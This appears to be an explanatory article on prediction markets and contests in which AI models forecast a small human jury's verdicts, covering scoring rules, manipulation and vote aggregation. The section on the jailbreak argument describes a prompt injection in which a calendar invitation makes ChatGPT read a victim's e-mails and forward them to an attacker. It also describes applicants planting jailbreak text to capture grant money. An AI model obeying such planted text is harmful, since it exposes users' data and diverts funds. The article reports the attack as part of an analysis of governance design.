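# Prediction markets for AI models settled by a small human jury

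## Markets that predict what a human jury would say

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payout depends on the answer to a question, so the price of a contract works as a forecast. In most of these markets, a public event such as an election determines the answer. A smaller group of designs uses the verdict of a few trusted people instead. Many AI models forecast what those people would say on a large set of questions, and the people answer a small part of the set. Their answers determine which models earn money and have a say over the remaining questions. The best-known advocate of the idea is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly and that can run programs as well as record payments). He calls the general practice of designing markets to bring out particular information "info finance". The narrower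 technique of predicting, with little human effort, what a slow, trusted human process would conclude is called "distilled human judgement". A juror in these designs is anyone whose judgment settles a market or scores a model.

Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays to mark but time for only 100. She invites anyone with a computer model to submit marks for all 1,000. After submissions close, she picks 100 essays at random, marks them carefully, and compares her marks with each model's. Model A's marks differ from hers by four points on average and model B's by nine, so A's builder wins the prize and she uses A's marks for the other 900 essays. The sampling rate, the share of all questions that jurors judge, is 10% here.

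The scheme works mainly because the essays the teacher reads are chosen at random. No builder knows which ones she will read, so getting 100 essays right and guessing the rest would fail. On average, only ten of those 100 would be in her sample, and the builder would have guessed on the other 90 essays in it. Her judgment therefore affects the marks of essays she never reads, though through a model that somebody else built. The prize goes to whoever best predicts her marks, so if she is biased toward long essays, a model with the same bias will beat one that marks fairly, and will then mark the other 900 essays that way.

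### Prices, settlement and the missing answer

The teacher could have run a market instead of a contest. The simplest contract on a prediction market pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 60 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and has reason to buy, while someone who thinks it has a 50% chance has reason to sell. Their trades move the price until few people expect to profit by moving it further, and onlookers can then read the price as a rough probability. A contract can also track a quantity. For example, a contract on a single essay might pay one cent per mark, so a price of 62 cents is a forecast of 62 marks. Settling a contract means setting its final value, which determines who gains and who loses.

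Such a market is useful to people who never trade in it. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* quotes Buterin describing Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange, as "a betting site" for people who bet and "a news site" for people who only read the charts.

An election takes place whether or not anybody bets on it, so a market on it needs only an oracle, which is the person, body or voting system that tells a blockchain what happened. But a jury's opinion of essay 417 does not exist until somebody pays to ask the jury. Most contracts on such opinions will never get an answer, so the designer has to specify what happens to them. A trader who knows that the teacher has misjudged an essay can profit only by predicting the misjudgment. And because jurors create the answer, anyone who can sway a few of them can trade on the result.

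For questions that may never get an answer, designers use a conditional market, in which bets count only if a stated event happens. The economist Robin Hanson based a form of government, "futarchy", on such markets. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposed that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and that a proposal become law when betting markets estimate that it would raise that measure. Buterin takes from futarchy the conditional contract and the division of labour between people who say what they want and speculators who work out the rest.

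*An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) illustrates the mechanics with a bank bail-out. Two tokens each promise $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP in ten years' time, but one is valid only if the government rescues the banks and the other only if it does not. Over two weeks the rescue token's price averages $24.94 and the other's $26.20, so the government does not rescue the banks. The exchange reverses every trade in the rescue token, and ten years later holders of the other token collect according to GDP at that time. The teacher's contest becomes a market in the same way if trades are conditional on her marking the essay. If she marks it, the trades stand and her mark settles them; otherwise, all the traders get their money back.

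The same essay gives a reason to bet on a jury's answer instead of a real-world outcome. Buterin imagined a company that sets its chief executive's pay by comparing two markets, one on the share price if she stays and one on the price if she leaves. The markets stand at $7.70 and $7.40, so she seems to add 30 cents. An analyst who believes that she adds eight cents, but can forecast the share price only to within $2.50, has almost no safe way to profit from the error. The executive will probably stay, so the exchange will probably reverse the trades on her leaving, and the analyst will be left with a large bet against the whole company. Buterin concluded that futarchy suits big decisions better than small ones. A jury can answer directly how much she contributed, so a trader who disagrees with the price can bet on that question alone, though the market then settles on an opinion.

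### From a moderator named Doug to a market of models

Buterin had sketched the jury version for social media in an earlier post on Ethereum's research forum, *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that holds money in common and makes decisions by voting on a blockchain.) Every message on a network gets a small market, in which users bet at even odds on whether a moderator called Doug would approve it. If 40 units of ETH, Ethereum's currency, back a message and 30 oppose it, each backer has only three quarters of the stake at risk, so that the sides match. Software hides any message with more money against it than for it. Doug inspects perhaps fewer than 0.01% of messages, a day or two late, picking them at random or with a probability that rises with the money at stake. Bets on all other messages are refunded. Because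 Doug might inspect any message, bettors have a reason to treat every message as if he will. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar system without betting in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), in which a trusted moderator makes a limited number of rulings and a machine-learning model predicts the others.

Readers of Buterin's post soon asked why anyone would bet in favour of obvious spam, and who would pay the people betting against it if nobody did. Buterin answered that spammers would bet on their own messages to keep them visible for longer, and that their losses would pay for the policing. He granted that successful manipulation could then never fall quite to zero, since without it nobody would earn anything by watching. He also limited the scheme to unambiguously malicious messages. In more subjective cases, he wrote, a vote should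 poll the community's own opinion, not its guess at a moderator's opinion.

By November 2024 Buterin had dropped that restriction. In *From prediction markets to info finance*, he applied the scheme to DAO decisions and suggested it for funding public goods, where hardly anything is unambiguous. He defined info finance as a discipline where you "start from a fact that you want to know" and then deliberately design a market to get it from the participants, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*. Ordinary financial markets also reveal information, but as a by-product of people's wish to invest or hedge.

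Buterin also argued that markets with little money in them tend to work badly, because a competent analyst will not spend days on research to win a few hundred dollars, and dull questions attract few naive traders to win from. An AI model can do the analysis for very little, so he expected reasonably good information even from markets with $10 of volume. Where a subsidy proved necessary, he thought a very small one per question would do. The subsidy usually goes through a market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell, and that loses money to traders who know better. In a later account of who loses money on prediction markets, summarised by MyToken, Buterin called the people who pay for such programs "info buyers", a group that includes the teacher with her prize.

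Distilled human judgement is meant for a community that has a way of judging questions that everybody trusts but that is slow and expensive. For each question, the community opens a market on what that process would decide and puts a little money into the market maker. It runs the process in only about 0.01% of cases, chosen at random, by trading volume or by some mixture, and pays the traders according to the verdict. In the other cases, Buterin suggested, it could reverse the trades, pay everyone nothing, or take whichever of 0 or 1 is closer to the average price as the truth. He credited the idea to Hanson. Traders who predict the process well make money and the others lose it, so he argued that prices should come to resemble the verdicts over time.

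That last step is a claim about incentives, whose strength depends on the payment formula. If the jury judged 0.01% of questions, a community with 10,000 questions a year would send it one, and a model that was wrong about the other 9,999 might never be penalized. Real trials, including Ethereum's Deep Funding experiment, have used much higher rates.

The 2024 essay compares the market to an engine and the trusted mechanism outside it to a steering wheel. Buterin used the comparison as the title of his February 2025 essay, "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". In that essay, humans supply a few hundred well-considered bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and an open field of models supplies the volume. A few hundred bits can be enough to choose among models. Picking one model out of 128 takes seven bits when every answer is reliable, and many more when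 jurors err or disagree. The same few hundred bits would contribute little to writing the answers from scratch, so the jury depends on somebody having entered a model worth choosing.

### The jailbreak argument

In September 2025, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT prompted Buterin to argue against letting one AI allocate public money. OpenAI had just allowed ChatGPT to connect to outside tools such as e-mail and calendars, and Eito Miyamura, who founded the AI data company EdisonWatch, showed how to abuse the connection. An attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation containing a jailbreak, a text written to make a model disregard its instructions. The victim doesn't need to accept the invitation. When the victim next asks ChatGPT to look at the calendar, the model reads the text, follows it, searches the victim's e-mails and forwards them to the attacker. In a post of 13 September, reproduced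 in Cointelegraph's *Buterin says AI-run crypto governance a ‘bad idea’ due to jailbreaks* (2025), Buterin warned that if an AI allocates funding, applicants will plant a jailbreak and the words "gimme all the money" wherever the model might read them.

Grant applicants are unusually well placed to do this, since they write the proposals, web pages and code comments that the model reads. With a single fixed model, an applicant who has access to a copy can also test phrasings in private until one works, and that phrasing will keep working until somebody replaces the model.

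Buterin instead proposed "an open market where anyone can contribute their models", in which anyone can trigger a spot check by a human jury. Suppose a hidden instruction causes one model to estimate a project's fair share of a fund at 40%, when a jury would say 2%. Someone whose model was unaffected can sell at 40, call for a spot check, and gain 38 points when the jury decides on 2%. The owner of the affected model bears the loss and has less money to trade with next time. Buterin called this more robust than one hard-coded model because nobody in charge has to notice the attack or agree on a remedy. He added that it "gives you model diversity in real time".

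The 2025 post lets anyone send a case to the jury, whereas the 2024 essay selected cases at random or by trading volume. This exposes cheating sooner, but the people who request checks now choose much of what the jury sees, and they can waste its time.

This argument depends mostly on diversity among the entrants' models, and Buterin's post gives no evidence for it. If forty entrants build on the same two or three language models, one hidden instruction may mislead all forty and leave nobody to trade against them. The jurors may be misled too, because a text that fools the language models can influence the advice jurors get from them. AMBCrypto's *Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin* quotes a follow-up in which Buterin wrote that the whole system has to start from some signal that people trust, and that realistically this means a human jury whose members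 are "aided by all the LLMs".

The follow-up also described a milder form of cheating, "the AI-facing equivalent of wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy". An applicant can learn what models reward and polish exactly that without jailbreaking the model. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reports that Sreeram Kannan, founder of the Ethereum project EigenLayer, replied to Buterin that developers would soon fix jailbreaks. He may be right, but no patch will stop applicants from tailoring their applications to the models.

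Kannan also had a more fundamental objection. Conditional markets seemed to him very weak for public goods, because the best thing to fund "doesn't even have a correct answer in the future". The jury design makes it possible to settle a market by defining the correct answer as whatever the jury says. But the jurors may not know what deserves the money, and a model's perfect record of predicting them is no evidence that they do. Buterin's early restriction to plain spam kept this problem small, since most people can recognise spam.

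### Its nearest relatives

An AI judge is one model that rules on every question. In daily use it would look much like the jury design, because at a sampling rate of 0.01% models produce at least 9,999 of every 10,000 answers under both. The difference is that an AI judge that gives a bad answer stays in place until its operator notices and acts, whereas in the jury design a rival can profit from the mistake as soon as a verdict exposes it. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that Buterin's stated worry about "AI as a governor" covered both long-standing AI safety concerns and the nearer prospect of an expensive crash.

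In an ordinary vote, people state their own preferences and the count is the result, so no vote can be incorrect. Bettors in a market settled by a jury have to predict the jury's verdict, and they lose money if they bet on their own view and the jury disagrees. Voting by AI agents still differs from such a market. According to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a critical post on the Ethereum research forum, Buterin suggested in February 2026 that personal AI agents, called "AI Stewards", should learn from their users' past actions and vote in DAOs on their behalf. Each agent would try to match its own user's preferences, and no jury would score it.

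Some markets settle without a trusted human answer. *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (Ethereum Foundation, 2015) describes how Augur, an early prediction market on Ethereum, has a crowd vote on what happened and rewards everyone who voted with the majority. Voters who expect the others to be honest are rewarded for honesty, but voters who expect the others to lie are rewarded for telling the same lie. Voters have an obvious answer to converge on when the question is who won an election, but not when it is which of two pieces of software is better. Buterin's option of taking the average price as the truth in unjudged markets carries a similar risk, since traders there earn by predicting one another, and only the occasional verdict ties the price to the jury.

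How cases are chosen for that occasional verdict matters as much as how often one happens. A reader's comment on *Meta Jury Markets*, Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about betting on jury verdicts, gives a courtroom example. Suppose 99% of defendants want to stay out of prison, while 1% plead not guilty because they want publicity for an act they think is illegal but just. Juries rightly convict all the publicity-seekers. With no other verdicts to go on, the market predicts that juries always convict. The other 99% see the price and accept plea bargains, so no trial takes place that could show the price is wrong. The commenter proposed refusing all plea bargains in a random sample of cases.

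## How forecasters are paid when only some questions are judged

Random selection keeps a jury's verdicts representative of all the questions, but whether forecasters have a reason to answer honestly depends on the payment formula. A careless formula can reward dishonest forecasts even when the jury judges every question. Suppose the owner of a model thinks there is a 70% chance that the jury will approve a certain grant, and the organiser pays one cent for each percentage point that the forecast gave to the actual verdict. An honest forecast of 70% earns 70 cents on approval and 30 cents on refusal, or 58 cents on average. A forecast of 100% earns 70 cents on average, so the owner earns more by exaggerating.

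A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they report what they believe. The quadratic score, which goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, pays 1 − (y − x)² dollars, where y is the forecast and x is 1 if the jury approves and 0 if it refuses. A forecaster who believes the chance of approval is 0.7 and reports it earns 91 cents on approval and 51 cents on refusal, an average of 79 cents. Reporting 0.9 would average 75 cents, and reporting 1 would average 70. In general, someone who believes p and reports y earns (y − p)² dollars less on average than if they had reported p.

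When the verdict is a number, the formula also determines which number an honest forecaster reports. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that a squared penalty leads forecasters to report their mean, while an absolute penalty leads them to report their median. If a project has a 60% chance of getting nothing from the jury and a 40% chance of getting 50 marks, the mean is 20 and the median is zero. The teacher who ranked models by their average gap from her own marks was therefore rewarding medians. A funder who did the same could leave many long shots with no money.

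A market applies the same formula to a series of forecasts. Each trader who moves the price receives the new price's score minus the old price's score, and so earns money only by improving the forecast. The sponsor's total cost cannot exceed the gap between the opening price's score and a perfect score. However, the incentive applies to each trade separately, and Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that someone who trades repeatedly may gain by misleading the others and correcting the price later.

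### Multiplying the payment

Now let the jury judge each question with a known probability π that does not depend on anybody's forecast. If the jury judges the question, the organiser pays S/π, where S is the forecast's score. Otherwise, the organiser pays nothing. The forecaster's expected payment is

π × (expected S ÷ π) + (1 − π) × 0 = expected S,

which is what the forecaster would expect if the jury judged the question for certain. The report that maximises one therefore maximises the other. With 1,000 questions and 50 verdicts, π is 5% and each judged score counts twenty times. A forecaster who expects 79 cents a question expects $790 in total, either from 1,000 ordinary payments or from 50 payments of about $15.80.

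Without the division, forecasters would still do best by reporting what they believe, since multiplying every expected score by 5% does not change which report scores highest. But the reward for research would be twenty times smaller. Suppose a model that does no research forecasts 50% on every question and earns 75 cents on average. By spending one cent per question on reading the applicant's code, it learns whether the chance of approval is 70% or 30%, and its average rises to 79 cents. If the jury judges all 1,000 questions, the model's owner spends $10 on research and earns $40 more. If the organiser judges 50 questions and simply cancels the rest, the same $10 earns only $2 more. Nobody would do the research, and the forecast would stay at 50% on every question.

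The table works out four arrangements for this forecaster, assuming that the verdicts are independent of one another.

| Arrangement | Average payment | Standard deviation | Gain from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury judges all 1,000 questions | $790 | $6 | $40 |
| Jury judges 50, organiser cancels the rest | $39.50 | $1.30 | $2 |
| Jury judges exactly 50, scores count 20 times | $790 | $26 | $40 |
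| Each question has its own 5% draw, scores count 20 times | $790 | $112 | $40 |

Scaling restores the incentive but makes forecasters' income more variable. Most of the $112 in the last row comes from chance in how many questions the jury judges, so an organiser can remove that part by fixing the number at 50. At the rate of 0.01% that Buterin mentioned, each score would be multiplied by 10,000, and a forecaster with a thousand questions would usually earn nothing. The derivation above assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* calls this assumption "hardly compelling" for human beings. People who dislike risk tend to move their reports toward the middle to make their payments vary less.

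Refundable markets also tie up traders' money. A trader who puts $1 into each of 1,000 markets can't use that $1,000 until the jury reports, though only about $50 of it is in markets the jury judges. If a designer scales the payments by letting each trader lose up to twenty times the stake, every trader has to deposit the possible loss on every question in advance, which comes to $20,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their scaled contracts needed either variable payouts or large upfront costs, and they considered both undesirable.

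### Tokens that share a dollar among the judged questions

*Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta's specification for markets on the value of Ethereum's open-source software, offers a way around the deposits. One of its markets concerns the originality score, the share of its money that a project keeps instead of passing on to the software it depends on. Jurors will score only some of the projects. Anyone can buy a full set of tokens, one for each project, for $1, and can turn a full set back into $1 at any time. If the jury judges s projects, each of those projects' tokens pays 1/s of a dollar and the others pay nothing. The full set therefore always pays $1, whichever projects the jury picks.

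With 1,000 projects and 50 verdicts, a token costs a tenth of a cent and pays two cents if the jury judges its project. This twentyfold increase is the factor 1/π. It comes from dividing a fixed sum among only the tokens whose projects are judged, so neither the trader nor the sponsor has to cover a larger debt. A trader who deposits $1,000 gets 1,000 tokens for every project and has $20 at stake on each of the 50 that the jury judges. In refundable markets, the same deposit would put $1 at stake on each.

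To bet on a score, the trader splits a project's token into an UP token, which pays the jury's score as a fraction of the original token, and a DOWN token, which pays the rest. If UP trades at 0.6 of a token and the jury gives the project 0.8, a trader who had swapped all 1,000 tokens for UP collects $26.67 instead of the $20 from keeping them. The specification uses similar tokens for the shares that a project's dependencies receive.

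The UP token and the token it came from both become worthless if the jury doesn't judge the project. The price of the UP token in terms of the other token is therefore a forecast of the project's score if the jury judges it, however likely that is. Such forecasts also hold for unjudged projects only if the jury's choice of projects is unrelated to their scores.

Some questions can have a higher chance of being judged than others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's test. If students know that some questions are likelier to count, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing its grade by that chance. Similarly, a jury could judge one in five large grants and one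 in fifty small ones, as long as scores are multiplied by five for the large grants and by fifty for the small ones.

### When prices choose the questions

The derivation fails once forecasters can influence π. Economists met this problem in decision markets, where prices determine which option is chosen and the exchange cancels bets on the other, as in Buterin's bail-out example. In a case from Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, and market prices imply a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she reports this, the company picks wind and cancels the solar market, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she expects to gain 2/9 of a point under a quadratic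 score.

In a jury market, prices can similarly determine which questions reach the jury. Yeung and colleagues derive their originality prices on the explicit condition that the jury chooses projects at random and that traders do not know the choice in advance. But in the same document, they propose that the jury settle markets that are volatile, that show signs of manipulation, or that somebody has paid to have judged. They do not explain how the two rules fit together.

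Suppose the jury would give a project an originality score of 0.5, but its maintainer wants it to keep 80% of its money. He buys UP tokens until the price reaches 0.8. Under random selection with scaled payments, he expects to lose as much as if the jury judged every project. If the jury judges only volatile markets, he can raise the price slowly over several weeks, and his project will probably never be judged. The tokens he gave up and the tokens he bought will then both expire worthless, so the manipulation costs him nothing and his project keeps the extra money.

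Yeung and colleagues give the same answer to manipulation that Buterin gave for jailbroken models, which is that a rival can trade against the false price or pay for a verdict. They expect this threat to deter manipulation and keep paid verdicts rare. But paid verdicts can also bias prices. Suppose half of a group of similar projects would score 0.8 and half 0.4, and only the maintainers know which are which. If only the maintainers of the better projects pay for verdicts, every verdict will be 0.8. Because trades count only when there is a verdict, 0.8 is then the right price for every project in the group, including those that would have scored 0.4. A well-informed rival could correct this by buying DOWN tokens in a weak project and paying for a verdict, but only where the profit covers the jury's fee, which it won't in a market that holds a few dollars.

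Chen and colleagues address this with a decision scoring rule, a formula that depends on the forecast, the outcome and how likely each option was to be chosen. The simplest version divides any proper score by the probability of the option that was chosen. The probabilities may depend on prices in any way, since they cancel out of the expected payment just as π did. But every option must keep some chance of selection, because two experts who disagree only about a question that the jury is certain to ignore have the same best report, which cannot match both their beliefs. The organiser can settle the probabilities after trading ends, as long as forecasters know that none will be zero.

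In a version for Deep Funding, the organisers might flag 40 of 1,000 markets as volatile or suspicious when trading closes. The jury would then draw 20 of those 40 at random and 30 of the other 960. A flagged market would have a 1 in 2 chance of a verdict, so its scores would count twice, while an ordinary market's 1 in 32 chance means its scores would count 32 times. Each judged flagged project's token would pay 0.2 cents and each judged ordinary project's token 3.2 cents, and a full set would still pay exactly $1. No trader could gain by getting a market flagged or by keeping it off the list. However, token buyers would not know which of the two amounts a token might pay, and payouts in ordinary markets would vary more than if every market had the same chance of being judged.

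In ordinary decision markets, the condition that every option keeps some chance of being chosen is hard to meet. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers, who would have to commit to sometimes hiring the slower one. They concede that this commitment is not credible, because managers prefer faster developers. A jury that draws cases by lot gives up much less, at worst a morning spent on a dull project. In this respect, decision scoring rules suit jury markets better than the decisions they were designed for.

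The cancellation creates a problem for Buterin's proposal that anyone may call for a spot check, because a trader who expects the same profit with or without a jury verdict has no financial reason to request one. Tokens that pay 1/s do give traders a reason, since paying for a verdict in a market with a 5% chance of one makes the expected profit there about twenty times larger. That increase also rewards people for influencing what the jury sees. To encourage requests without that side effect, a designer would have to reward useful ones separately, for instance with a bounty when the verdict is far from the market price.

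### Paying forecasters to agree with one another

Some designs try to use fewer verdicts by comparing forecasters with each other. Peer prediction schemes pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports, as Augur's vote does. Honesty can be an equilibrium in these schemes, meaning that it is each person's best choice as long as the others are honest, but so can everyone doing no work.

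In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this problem for students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but students can see its length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all grade by length, they all agree, and a scheme that rewards agreement will reward them. The paper proves that any scheme that relies only on the students' reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports should vary, will in some settings leave every student better off if they all use a shortcut like this than if they all grade honestly.

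Teaching assistants can break up the lazy arrangement by checking some of the essays. In a paper subtitled *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, Gao and colleagues compared two ways of handling the unchecked essays, a peer-prediction payment and a flat payment to every student. The flat payment needed no more checking than any peer-prediction scheme they examined, and it made honesty each student's best choice whatever the rest of the class did.

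Suppose, for example, that careful reading takes effort a student values at one point, and that when an assistant checks the essay, a careful grade earns ten points more than a grade based on length. With a flat payment for unchecked essays, a 10% chance of checking is enough to cover the effort. Now add a peer-prediction payment in a class where everyone else grades by length, and suppose that a student who reads carefully loses two points on each unchecked essay. The expected gain from careful reading is 10p − 2(1 − p) − 1, which is positive only when p, the chance of checking, exceeds 25%. The organiser could set the weaker goal of leaving students better off when everyone reads carefully than when everyone grades by length, but Gao and colleagues proved that this too takes at least as much checking as the flat payment does.

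Gao and colleagues' result assumes that rewards cost the organiser nothing, as with grades and badges, that the teaching assistants' marks are noisy but unbiased, and that the chance of checking does not depend on the reports. They suggested that relaxing the last assumption might catch lazy agreement more efficiently, which supports sending jurors to suspicious markets if the payments adjust for it. In contests among AI models, entrants built on the same language model all have its first guess, and they can agree on it without further work, just as students grading essays can agree by judging length. Settling unjudged markets by their average price would reward entrants for sharing that guess, whereas paying only on jury verdicts would not.

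Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a more sophisticated way to pay forecasters without verdicts. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast stands in for the truth. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, and the market pays each earlier forecaster according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, measured against the final one. If the organisers want about 20 forecasters paid for improvement and set k at five, the market should have a 1 in 25 chance of closing after each report. Each forecaster then has roughly an 18% chance of getting the flat fee.

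The scheme needs the gap of k forecasters. Someone paid against the next person's report could profit by pushing that person toward a confident view. But the final forecaster can draw on the private information of at least k more people, which outweighs the effect of one misleading report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when k is large enough. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on anybody else's forecast, so all the scored forecasters earn nothing.

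The proof requires forecasters to start from the same prior beliefs, to know that they do, and to hold information that is independent given the true answer. Twenty models trained on much the same text hardly meet the last condition, since they will tend to make the same errors and later forecasts will add little new information. The 2023 paper reports no experiment and calls running one the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market of this type as a bubble without a fundamental value. It also dismisses an apparent success, in which researchers settled a market on scientific replications at its own closing prices. The traders had expected an ordinary settlement, so their behaviour does not show how traders act when they know that no answer is coming.

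Srinivasan and colleagues mention a variant close to the jury design, in which an organiser with k trusted people makes them the last k forecasters. Honest reporting then follows by working backward from the end. But the trusted people would see every model's forecast before giving their own, so jurors who do not see the prices provide a more independent check.

### Prizes for the best model

Many trials skip the market and hold a contest like the teacher's. Such a contest isn't a proper scoring rule, even though the organiser may well rank the entries by one, because entrants care about their rank and not their score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports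 anything above 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

Exaggeration is only one form of the distortion. Suppose that three forecasters all know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly report the mean, 0.5, they tie, and a random draw gives each a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one of them reports slightly less than 0.5, she wins almost half the time. Andrew Landgraf reasoned in a similar way when he won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish among the prizes.

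Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery instead. Each of n entrants starts with a 1/n chance, which rises or falls according to the gap between the entrant's score and the average of the others' scores. With the forecasts of 80% and 90% above, the forecaster at 80% wins the lottery 48.5% of the time if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Honesty is now the best strategy, even for entrants who dislike risk, because all they can do is raise their chance of a single prize. But the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than the worse one. To identify the best entrant more reliably, the organiser can hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain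 to win.

In a contest settled by a jury, only the judged questions help pick the winner, not the 950 that the jury never sees. The result also requires that learning one outcome does not help a forecaster predict the others. That is doubtful with a small jury, because a verdict that shows jurors' taste for well-known projects changes the forecast for every other well-known project.

Contests do more harm when the organiser uses the winning entry than when they average all the entries. Witkowski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in one model of forecasters' information, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts, because the exaggerations offset the caution that averaging introduces. They add that better methods of combining forecasts can make good use of honest reports. The contest version of Deep Funding applies the best-scoring models'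 weights to the whole network of projects, so any gamble that wins on the judged part also affects the rest.

Prizes also reward entering many times. A builder who submits ten models and pays nothing for the nine that lose should make them differ widely, since only the luckiest one counts. The lottery does not fix this. If ten entrants are similarly accurate, each has about a 10% chance of winning, but one who enters again under a second name has two chances in eleven, or about 18%.

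Yeung and colleagues claim that a market solves the problem, and it does remove the incentive to enter opposite forecasts. A builder who backs two opposite forecasts with equal amounts of money ends up with UP and DOWN tokens that add back to the token he started with, so his losing models cost him as much as the winning one earns. But influence over the result now depends partly on wealth, because models with more money behind them move prices further, and a good model has no effect if its builder has no money. Yeung and colleagues therefore kept a prize contest open alongside the market for builders with no money to stake.

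## What a small sample of human judgments can show

Payment formulas treat a verdict as the definitive answer, but jurors misjudge things and disagree with one another, and an organiser usually has only a few hundred verdicts. The organiser can use them to pick the best model, settle bets, or correct a model's average error, and jurors' random mistakes affect each use differently. Suppose the teacher's marks are sometimes five points too high and sometimes five points too low. Over 100 essays, most of these mistakes cancel out when she compares two models or works out how generous a model is on average. But a bet on essay 417 depends on her mark for that essay alone, so any mistake in it affects the payout.

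Deep Funding's jurors mostly compare software projects in pairs, picking the one that is worth more to Ethereum and saying by what multiple. David Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, defends such comparisons on the ground that people find it easier to prefer A to B than to say that A should get 30% of the money and B 20%. Gasquez has competed in Deep Funding's contests and criticised them at length. The organisers must turn the comparisons into shares before a market on a project's share of the money can settle.

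### Turning comparisons into weights

Solidity is the main language for writing programs on Ethereum, go-ethereum is software that lets a computer join the network, and Remix is an editor for Solidity code. Suppose three jurors each compare two of these projects. One says Solidity is worth 4 times as much as go-ethereum, another says go-ethereum is worth twice as much as Remix, and the third says Solidity is worth 8 times as much as Remix.

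Logarithms turn these multiples into differences. The natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 8 are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. The first two add up to the third, so the votes are consistent. If Remix has a score of 0, go-ethereum has 0.69 and Solidity 2.08. Reversing the logarithm gives values of 1, 2 and 8. Normalisation then divides each value by their total, 11, to give shares that add up to 100%.

Now a fourth juror says that Solidity is worth 999 times as much as Remix. The logarithm of 999 is 6.91, and no set of scores fits both 2.08 and 6.91, so the organisers have to choose a formula that gives each misfit a penalty, then find the scores with the smallest total penalty. Under squared error, a vote's influence on the scores grows in proportion to its misfit, and the fourth vote raises Solidity's score to 4.01. Huber loss works like squared error for small misfits, but beyond a threshold the penalty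 grows linearly and a vote's influence stops increasing. One entrant's method in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* sets the threshold at 1, which is a misfit by a factor of about 2.7. With that threshold, Solidity's score rises only to 2.75.

| Votes and formula | Solidity | go-ethereum | Remix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three consistent votes | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| The 999 vote added, squared error | 89.8% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
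| The 999 vote added, Huber loss | 80.4% | 14.4% | 5.2% |

Under Huber loss, any multiple above about 42 would have had the same effect here as 999, so a juror gains nothing by exaggerating further. But the vote still reduces Remix's share by more than two fifths.

The first three votes are invented, but the 999 is a real juror's vote. Allan Niemerg, who built a later version of the jurors' voting app, writes in his post *Lessons from Building Verdict* that reconciling that vote with all the others gave Solidity roughly 25% of the funding. He asks whether the juror intended this and points out that the first app offered no way to find out.

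Huber loss offers little protection against extreme votes where few people have voted. If a single vote connects a project to all the others, the scores can match that vote exactly, however extreme it is, which leaves no error for the formula to limit. Deep Funding's votes were also sparse, though less so. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez analysed 407 comparisons of 47 projects by 37 jurors and found that 252 of the 321 different pairs had been judged by only one juror each. The average project had been compared with about 14 others, but some projects had few comparisons, and a few votes had a disproportionate effect on the scores. He then removed jurors one at a time and recalculated the weights with the contest's formula. Removing one juror, who had cast 17 votes, changed the weights by 34% on average, while removing the next most influential changed them by 5%.

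Settlement therefore depends on the formula as well as the votes. Yeung and colleagues chose Huber loss for the market and squared error for the contest that ran alongside it. In the example above, a model that gave Solidity 80% would be almost perfect in the market and about ten points off in the contest, on the same four votes. Gasquez's public notes, *Personal bits of knowledge*, call for a clearer process for deciding who picks the formula and why. They also report that, in the pilot, Huber loss gave some projects weights that jurors found unreasonable, including 30% for the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum. An organiser who picks the formula after seeing the votes can change who wins money without changing any votes.

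### How often jurors agree

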